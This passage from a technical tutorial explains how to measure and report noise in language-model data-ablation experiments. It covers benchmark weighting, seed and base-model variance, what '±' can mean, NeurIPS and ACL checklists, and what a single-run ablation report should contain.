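where C is the number of categories. In the example, mathematics, coding and safety would each count for a third. This can increase the influence of a volatile test, because the only coding benchmark now has a weight of 1/3 instead of 1/10.

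When averaging benchmarks, it is better to weight them by what the model is for, and to set the weights before seeing the results. Weighting each benchmark by the inverse of its variance gives the most precise average if they all measure the same gain, but a data component rarely has the same effect everywhere, and these weights would make the most stable tests count most, whatever the model is for. The noise of the volatile tests can then be reduced separately. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that running the programming test LiveCodeBench ten times per model was enough to move it from the high-variance group to the stable one. *Olmo 3* averages within clusters of similar tests, evaluates more examples on noisy tasks, and removes a benchmark from the average if its noise would dominate. Whatever the weights, the table should still show the separate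 scores. In *Tulu 3*, the 19-point effect of the persona data was visible only in the IFEval column.

### The same data on other base models

In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to test whether a dataset has the same effect on different base models. For their main comparison, they fine-tuned ten base models of seven to nine billion weights on 1,000 examples from each of ten datasets and tested them on 12 benchmarks.

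Some effects appeared across many models. The general instruction datasets Alpaca and UltraChat usually raised scores, mathematics data helped most on mathematics, and the older FLAN collections lowered most scores. Base models from the same family, such as Llama 3 and its Chinese and Japanese versions, responded in similar ways. But some models gained from almost every dataset and others from hardly any. Two datasets could also have similar effects on one model and conflicting effects on another. Harada and colleagues call this relationship synergy between datasets, but they calculated it by correlating the gains of models trained on each dataset separately, so it isn't the interaction that a factorial design measures.

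As further evidence that the models respond alike, they note that five principal components, or underlying patterns, explain over 90% of the variance in the results. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysis covered only 12 benchmarks and so had at most 12 components. A few would explain most of the variance if the benchmarks simply rose and fell together.

The differences between models are uncertain too. The study describes no repeated seeds, and the team chose its training settings in trials on Llama 3 alone, so a dataset might appear to suit Llama better because the learning rate did. Noise also weakens the correlation between two models' results, even when the datasets affect both models equally. If the true effects of the datasets have a standard deviation of s and each score has noise with standard deviation e, the results of two rounds of training on the same base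 model will have an expected correlation of about s²/(s² + e²), which is 0.5 when s and e are both 1 point.

This may help explain a result from *OpenDataArena* (2025), a project that fine-tunes base models on more than 120 public datasets under fixed settings. The correlation between dataset rankings on Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 was 0.90 for mathematics datasets but −0.32 for general ones. Qwen3 may need different general data, or it may already do so well on the general tests that scores hardly differ between datasets and noise determines the ranking. Repeating some of the runs on one of the two models would help distinguish these explanations.

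Changing only the size within a family seems to matter less. Wu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the rankings of data subsets on Qwen models with 1.5 and 7 billion weights. Methods that use a model to select data depend more on the family. In *InstructDiff* (2026), two models from the same family chose 60% to 64% of the same examples, compared with 15% to 20% for models from different families. *Pick the Mixture, Not the Samples* (2026) trained a Llama model on selected examples and compared the results with those from a stratified sample over five runs. Examples selected using a Qwen model's scores did no better than the sample (a difference of −0.030, p = 0.45), while those selected using Llama's scores beat it by 0.091 (p = 0.007).

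Large gains can carry over to other models. *Synthetic Hallucinations, Real Gains* (2026) fine-tuned three base models from different families on the same 100,000 code-completion examples, and exact-match scores on its main test rose by 15 to 35 points on all three. Part of the gain came from learning where to stop. When the base models' overlong answers were cut to the right number of lines, the gap narrowed, but the fine-tuned models still scored higher in every comparison.

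### The luck of pretraining

Two base models pretrained with the same data, design and settings can still differ, because pretraining has its own random seed. In *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, Yang and Park (2026) pretrained 278 very small models that differed only in their starting weights and data order, then fine-tuned them on the same task. The pretraining losses were within 5% of one another, but accuracy on the final test ranged from 7% to 50%.

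Yang and Park compared this with fine-tuning noise by fine-tuning 43 randomly chosen pretrained models with ten seeds each. The standard deviation was 3.6 points between pretrained models and 2.1 points between fine-tuning seeds, and the pretraining seed explained 73.6% of the variance. In a separate set of seven pretrained models with 14 fine-tuning seeds each, it explained 89.9%. The 73.6% figure is the better estimate because they chose those seven models to range from best to worst, which inflates the share.

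The task is very narrow. The models have six layers, and their pretraining text consists of geometric statements about 5,175 cities, such as the distance between two of them. They are then fine-tuned to give the angle between two lines joining cities, on questions that use only cities in the Americas or only cities elsewhere. The final test mixes the two groups, so it measures whether a model can extend the skill to combinations it wasn't fine-tuned on. The median model scored 89% on new questions of the kind used in fine-tuning, but these scores were a poor guide to which models would pass the harder test. Scores on an ordinary benchmark may depend much less on the pretraining seed.

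Some evidence comes from small but real language models in Pythia, an open family with ten pretraining runs at each of several sizes. Yang and Park taught these models facts about invented people and tested whether they could combine two facts, such as a person's city and that city's country. Accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across the ten models with 160 million weights and from 30% to 54% across the ten with 410 million. Each model had one fine-tuning seed in this comparison, so the ranges include fine-tuning noise.

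The pretraining seed matters to a data ablation mainly if it changes the gain. If one seed gives a base model that scores 5 points higher in both arms, the difference between the arms stays the same. Yang and Park fine-tuned every model on the same data, so their percentages measure how much scores vary and can't be used to estimate how much a gain varies.

### Why more seeds do not replace more base models

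Suppose the gain from the dialogues varies between base models with a standard deviation of τ, and scores vary between fine-tuning runs with a standard deviation of σ. If a team uses B base models and n seeds per arm on each, the average gain has a standard error of

√[τ²/B + 2σ²/(Bn)]

as an estimate of the gain on base models in general. Extra seeds shrink only the second term. The following table compares two ways of spending 14 runs, with σ at 1.0 point and leaving out noise from the questions:

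| Design | τ = 0 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One base model, seven seeds per arm | 0.53 | 0.73 | 1.13 |
| Seven base models, one seed per arm | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.65 |

Seven seeds on one base model share whatever is peculiar to that model, so treating them as seven tests of a general claim about synthetic dialogues is another case of pseudoreplication. The team can't estimate τ from runs on one base model, and their interval will be just as narrow whether the gain is universal or exists only on that model. With seven base models, the spread of the seven gains includes variation both between seeds and between models.

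The base models need to be reasonably independent. Llama 3 and two models derived from it provide less evidence than three models from different families, because related models tend to respond similarly to the same data. Each base model may also need its own learning-rate search, which takes more compute. Two or three base models are enough to reveal a gain that depends heavily on the choice of base model, but agreement among so few is weak evidence that the gain holds for others. If the data component had no effect, the measured changes on three independent base models would still be all positive or all negative a quarter of the time, compared with about 3% of the time for six.

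A team that will fine-tune only one base model can ignore τ. It should use its runs to test different seeds on that model, and limit its claim to that model.

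## How papers report variance, and how to judge a table that leaves it out

Readers usually can't repeat a comparison, so they have to judge it from the printed table. The scores may have an unlabeled "±" or no measure of noise at all.

### What "±" can mean

Suppose the team trains each arm with three seeds and prints 72.0 ± 1.0 with the synthetic dialogues and 70.4 ± 1.0 without them. The 1.0 could be the standard deviation of the three scores, the standard error of their mean, or half the width of a 95% confidence interval. The p-value for the gap of 1.6 points depends on which it is:

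| Meaning of "± 1.0" | Standard deviation between runs | p-value for the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of the mean | 1.7 | 0.32 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.4 | 0.008 |

A reader who mistakes a confidence interval for a standard error would dismiss a clear result, and one who mistakes a standard error for a confidence interval would believe a gap that noise could easily produce.

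"Standard deviation" can refer to two formulas. The usual formula for a sample divides the sum of squared deviations by n − 1, where n is the number of seeds. The population formula divides it by n, which makes the result 18% smaller with three seeds and 29% smaller with two. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) states that it uses the population formula and gives the number of seeds for every condition, so a reader can convert its figures to the sample version by multiplying them by √(n/(n − 1)).

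The label also has to identify what varied. For the full-mixture arm, the standard error is 2.0 points over the 500 questions, 0.6 points over three seeds, and about 0.3 points over ten repeated tests of one trained model. The standard errors in OpenThoughts are mostly of the last kind. A reader can sometimes rule out a meaning by calculation. Here, "± 1.0" can't be a standard error over questions, because that would be 2.0 points.

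Running an experiment with different seeds may not involve any training. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) reports a score of 26.61 ± 0.00 over three seeds on an emotion-recognition test and calls the result perfectly seed-stable. The seeds changed only which validation examples the team used to choose its settings. All three seeds led to the same settings, so the model gave the same answers each time.

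Seed noise and test-set noise can be compared only in the same unit. *Adapting Small Language Models to Romanized Nepali* describes the two as about equal, based on standard deviations of 0.62 to 0.97 points across seeds and a 95% interval over test items that was 1.7 to 2.0 points wide. Dividing that width by 3.92 converts it to a standard error of 0.43 to 0.51 points, so seed noise was roughly 1.2 to 2.2 times as large as test-set noise.

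AI companies often don't label what their error bars show. In *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors* (2026), Arawjo found that most of the error bars in their recent charts show one standard error to either side. Such a bar has only about a 68% chance of containing the true value, but people tend to read it as almost certain to contain it. Scale AI's leaderboard calls its bars only a "range", and Anthropic explained how it resampled the data for some of its bars but didn't say whether they showed a standard error or a confidence interval. Arawjo recommends labelled 95% confidence intervals, which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, already used.

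### Bold type and overlapping bars

Many tables print the highest score in each column in bold, so one row gets the bold type even if all the methods are equally good. In the main table of Wu and colleagues, who wrote the program that searches for data recipes, training on the full data has the bold GSM8K score for one model, 55.26, and the searched recipe is second with 54.58. The gap is 0.68 points, or nine questions out of 1,319, and each score has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

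Checking whether error bars overlap is a better habit, but it can make a difference look significant when it isn't, or hide one that is. Suppose two independent scores have the same standard error, s. Their difference has a standard error of 1.41s, so it reaches p = 0.05 when the scores are 2.77s apart. Bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the scores are only 2s apart, where p is 0.16. Bars that show 95% intervals overlap until the scores are 3.92s apart, where p is about 0.006, a figure Arawjo also gives.

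In the example with three seeds per arm, bars of one standard error run from 71.4 to 72.6 and from 69.8 to 71.0. The bars don't overlap, but the p-value for the gap is 0.12.

The opposite error, common when two models answer the same questions, is to conclude from overlapping error bars that the models can't be told apart. The University of Edinburgh's course notes *Error bars* warn that this conclusion is usually wrong. Single-run scores of 72.0% and 70.4% on 500 questions have 95% error bars of about ±3.9 and ±4.0 points, which would stop overlapping only if the gap reached about 8 points. With the paired standard error of 1.55 points, a gap of just over 3 points would be significant. An interval for the difference avoids both errors.

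The same notes recommend the standard deviation to show how much a future run will vary, which is what someone who plans to train one model with the recipe needs to know. The standard error shrinks as the team adds runs, even though the next model is no more predictable.

### What the conferences ask for

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete a checklist meant to help them reflect on matters such as reproducibility and transparency (NeurIPS, 2026). Its seventh question is whether the paper reports properly defined error bars or other appropriate information about statistical significance. Under the guidelines, authors should answer "yes" if they give error bars, confidence intervals or significance tests at least for the experiments that support their main claims. They should also state what varied, how they calculated the error bars, what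 they assumed, and whether the bars show a standard deviation or a standard error.

Authors can skip all of this by answering "no" and giving a good reason. The guidelines' example is that error bars would take too much computing, a reason NeurIPS (2022) already accepted. Authors can also answer "yes" without repeating training. The guidelines list starting weights and the split between training and test data as examples of what might vary, but they leave the choice to the authors, so a team with one run per arm can answer "yes" by giving an interval over the test questions.

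In a critical essay, *Standard error of what now* (2025), the computer scientist Ben Recht traces the history of the conference's question about error bars. The first version, from 2021, was closer to what a reader of an ablation needs. In a single line, the conference asked for error bars and gave repeated runs with different random seeds as the example. Recht considers that a reasonable check on whether a result is stable, but objects to the statistical rules that the conference added later.

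ACL Rolling Review, which handles submissions for the main conferences on language processing, has its own checklist. It asks for descriptive statistics such as error bars, and whether each result is a single run, an average or a maximum. It suggests repeating experiments with different seeds or putting an exact binomial interval around an accuracy. These are the parts of the two checklists that matter most for an ablation table:

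| Information | NeurIPS | ACL Rolling Review |
|---|---|---|
| Error bars, or a reason for leaving them out | Asks | Asks |
| Standard deviation or standard error | Asks | Doesn't ask |
| Single run, average or best run | Doesn't ask directly | Asks |
| Number of test examples | Asks about data splits | Asks |
| How the authors chose the training settings | Asks | Asks, including unsuccessful attempts |
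| Computing for unreported experiments | Asks | Asks |
| More than one training run per arm | Doesn't require | Doesn't require |

Neither checklist has an item on scores for individual test questions, paired comparisons or matched controls. The item on unreported experiments can still help a reader judge selection bias. If a table took six runs and the project used enough compute for 60, the authors probably tried many variants.

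Since EMNLP 2025, accepted papers have included the completed ACL checklist as an appendix, so readers can look up the authors' answers. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) also warns that incorrect or misleading answers can lead to rejection without review.

The justifications vary in quality. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) answers "no" because repeated pretraining runs cost too much, and points to the same trends across several model sizes and training setups. Those trends are some evidence that the results aren't due to luck, but they don't measure the noise in any one comparison. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) leaves out error bars where they wouldn't make sense or would clutter the plots. A paper can avoid clutter and still report the numbers by moving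 them to an appendix, as *Text as Partial Constraint* (2026) does. Its main tables give only averages, for readability, and a separate table gives the spread over seeds.

A persuasive justification is also easier to produce than another training run. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that checked NeurIPS authors' checklist answers. Having AI rewrite the justifications could make the model much more lenient without any improvement to the research.

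### What surveys of papers have found

*We need to talk about random seeds* surveys how 85 language-processing papers from 2015 to 2021 used random seeds. Bethard searched a large archive in June 2021 for "random seed" and "neural network", then removed irrelevant papers from the first 100 results. Of the remaining 85, 24 used one fixed seed and another 24 varied only the seed to compare methods. The other 37 used seeds to select a model, combine several models, or measure how sensitive a method was to the seed.

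Bethard classes the first two groups, 48 papers in all, as risky. Half of those papers did repeat their training, but Bethard objected that they varied only the random seed. The search probably missed many single-run papers, since authors who never mention a seed are likely to have used only one. It also predates today's fine-tuned chat models.

Variance reporting has improved in graph learning, which trains models on networks such as molecules or citations. In *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning*, Ritzert (2026) used language models to extract 27,723 results from 885 papers in the field. The share of papers reporting standard deviations rose from 36.4% in 2017 to about 80% in 2022 and has stayed there.

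These figures can't be carried over to data ablations in language-model papers. Ritzert's program skipped ablation tables and covered only papers with source files on a public server. It counted a paper as reporting standard deviations if more than 30% of its results had one. In ten papers that Ritzert checked by hand, 99.2% of the results the program extracted were correct, but it found only 63.9% of the results it should have. Many graph models are also far smaller than language models, so repeating their training takes less compute.

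A new method can look good because the methods it is compared with were run with poor settings. Repeating the runs and reporting standard deviations doesn't correct this. In 67.1% of the papers Ritzert analysed, at least one method had scored significantly better in an earlier paper. That share is probably too high, because Ritzert didn't correct for the number of comparisons and treated any difference as significant when neither paper gave a standard deviation.

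Arawjo cites an audit of 445 language-model benchmark papers, 16% of which used any statistical test. The audit didn't cover papers about training data, and a paper without a test may still report intervals. *Performance Consistency of Learning Methods for Information Retrieval Tasks* (2025) examined work closer to an ablation. None of the papers it built on reported the effect of changing the seed, although three claimed that one language model beat another by 0.8 to 1.7 percentage points. The study found that typical uncertainty was far larger than the average differences between methods. Its sample is a handful of papers on three classification tasks, so it shows that the problem exists but can't show how common it is. None of these surveys counted how many data-ablation tables are based on single runs.

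### Reading a table that has no error bars

A reader can still work out roughly how much noise a table should contain:

1. Find the number of test questions. If the paper leaves it out, the scores may reveal it, because each one is a whole number of right answers divided by the total. Wu and colleagues' GPQA scores of 21.20, 23.43 and 29.01 match 95, 105 and 130 right answers out of 448.
2. Estimate the standard error of a score p on N questions as √(p(1 − p)/N). For two models on the same questions, the standard error of the difference is usually about the same size.
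3. Borrow a range for the training noise from similar work, and label it as an assumption.
4. Count the variants, checkpoints, seeds and benchmarks that the authors tried, including any they mention only in an appendix.
5. Look for a matched control, and check whether the arms also differ in their number of examples, tokens or steps.
6. Write down the strongest claim that survives.

The third step is the weakest. *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), which tests whether AI agents can improve small language models, trained a four-billion-parameter model with three seeds for each of its agents' recipes. Most standard deviations were between 1 and 3 points, but one coding score's reached 6.9. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, argues against borrowing such figures at all. Detecting one particular difference took five seeds after training on 460 hours of speech and only one after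 960 hours. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, the Greek team holds that its conclusion that single runs are unreliable can carry over to other models, but not its 7.7-point range.

Borrowing is safest when the verdict is the same across the whole range of borrowed values. In the running example, the test has 500 questions, so the standard error of the gap is about 2.0 points by the rule in step 2. With no training noise, the threshold for significance is 3.9 points. If runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 to 3 points, the combined standard error is between √(2.0² + 2 × 1²) = 2.4 and √(2.0² + 2 × 3²) = 4.7 points, and the threshold is between 4.8 and 9.2 points. The gain of 1.6 points is below all three thresholds, so the verdict doesn't depend on the borrowed numbers.

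A gap of 6 points would be harder to judge because it would be significant at the lowest threshold in the range but not at the highest, so the reader should report both results. Some gaps are large enough to be significant at either end. In *Tulu 3*, removing the persona data lowered the IFEval score by 19.2 points, about twice the highest threshold for a test of roughly this size.

If the paper mentions ten versions of the dialogues, choosing the best could by itself account for most of the gain. If it has no control arm, the gain could also arise because the model trained without the dialogues saw fewer examples. A reader can conclude only that, in one run each, the model trained with the dialogues answered eight more of these 500 questions correctly than the model trained without them. The scores also don't show that the dialogues are useless.

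### A matched-seed ablation with small drops

Wu and colleagues also published a data ablation that does have standard deviations. Their search for a model with 1.5 billion weights had produced a recipe with four steps. It keeps examples with varied wording, then those that activate the model in ways similar to the benchmark questions, then removes near-duplicates, and finally draws a random subset. To test whether the order and choice of steps matter, they ran this recipe and four variants with the same three seeds. The last variant replaces the removal of duplicates with a step that adds back an earlier selection. The first three number columns are from the paper, and the last two are calculated from them:

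| Change to the recipe | Average score | Standard deviation | Drop | p-value without pairing | Correlation needed for p < 0.05 with pairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.61 | 0.47 | | | |
| Swap the first two steps | 40.68 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.045 | 0.77 |
| Remove duplicates earlier | 41.10 | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.24 | 0.94 |
| Keep duplicates | 40.94 | 0.26 | 0.67 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| Add an earlier selection instead | 40.72 | 0.53 | 0.89 | 0.054 | 0.75 |

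The p-values use a standard deviation of 0.50 points, pooled across all five recipes. The smallest is 0.045, but with four comparisons Holm's method requires it to be below 0.0125, so none of the drops is significant after correction. The column of standard deviations is headed only "Std", which leaves unclear whether Wu and colleagues used the sample or the population formula. If they used the population formula, the smallest p-value rises to 0.09.

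Matching the seeds could strengthen the evidence, but the table gives only the average of the paired drops, not their spread. For the swapped steps, the printed numbers are compatible with a paired p-value anywhere from 0.006 to 0.27. It would be below 0.05 only if the two recipes' scores had a correlation above 0.77 across the three seeds. There is little reason to expect a correlation that high, because the seed controls the random draw in the last step and each recipe leaves a different pool to draw from, so the same seed picks different examples. Printing the 15 individual scores would let readers calculate the paired p-value.

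Wu and colleagues point out that all four drops are positive. But every drop is measured against the same three runs of the original recipe, so together they are weaker evidence than four separate confirmations. If all five recipes were equally good, the original would still have the highest average one time in five.

The original recipe also had an advantage because the search selected it by its scores on these four benchmarks. Wu and colleagues' main table lists 42.23 as the search result for this model. If that was the same recipe, its average over three seeds is 0.6 points lower than that result, and its lead over the best rival in the main table shrinks from 1.7 to 1.1 points. The table also leaves out the sizes of the five training sets. Wu and colleagues kept the parameters of each step fixed, but the same parameters can leave a different number of examples when the steps run in a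 different order.

The table therefore supports the claim that the selected recipe averaged 0.5 to 0.9 points more than four close variants, over three runs each, on the benchmarks used to select it. Wu and colleagues cautiously conclude that order and composition "can affect performance" for this recipe, but the runs don't establish even that. With a standard deviation of 0.5 points, an 80% chance of detecting the largest drop requires about five seeds per recipe, and the same chance of detecting the smallest requires about 15. Based on the paper's timing records, each run takes 33 to 49 minutes on one server, so increasing all five recipes from three seeds to 15 would take another 33 to 49 hours.

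### A minimum report for one run per arm

Authors who can afford only one run per arm can't meet every standard. The ten-item minimum from Krishnamachari includes several independent runs, and the tutorial gives ten seeds as a practical floor. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a reporting standard for language models in software engineering, asks for a measure of stability, such as a standard deviation, as well as a confidence interval for each main result. One run can't supply the stability of training, but the rest of a useful report takes no further training:

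- the words "one training run per arm" in the caption of the table, with the seed and the rule for choosing the checkpoint
- the number of questions, and for the main comparison the number that only one of the two models got right
- an interval for the difference, with a label that says it covers the questions and not retraining
- the number of examples, tokens and steps in each arm, and whether the authors tuned the settings on one of them
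- how many variants, seeds and benchmarks the authors tried, including those that don't appear in the table
- each model's marks on every question, in a file that others can download.

Authors should also word their claims to match the evidence. *Large Language Models and Impossible Language Acquisition* (2026) does this well. It states that each condition had one run, calls all its comparisons descriptive, and asks for replication with at least five seeds. It gives intervals calculated within each run but warns that successive training steps are not independent observations.

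If the budget allows one more run, a second run of the full mixture is usually the best use of it. The Greek team advises doing this before the ablations, since it may show that the differences they are meant to measure are too small to detect. Two runs can reveal a large problem but can't show that the noise is small. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), a study of finding objects in images, uses single runs in its ablation tables, but it also repeats one configuration with three seeds on each dataset and reports that the standard deviation averaged 28% of the score. It treats differences below about 1 point as ties. That threshold is too low, because the standard deviations for individual datasets range from 0.84 to 4.10 points, and two single runs would have to differ by 2.3 to 11 points to be significant. Readers can correct the threshold themselves because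 the paper reports these standard deviations.

For the synthetic dialogues, the whole report fits under the table:

> Each arm was trained once (seed 42) and evaluated at the final checkpoint. The model trained with the dialogues answered 360 of 500 questions correctly, and the model trained without them answered 352. On 34 questions only the model with dialogues was right, and on 26 only the model without them was. The difference is 1.6 points, with a 95% interval of −1.4 to 4.6 that accounts for variation between questions but not between training runs. The arm without dialogues had 8,000 fewer examples, 7.2 million fewer tokens and 250 fewer steps. Only one version of the dialogues and one benchmark were tried.
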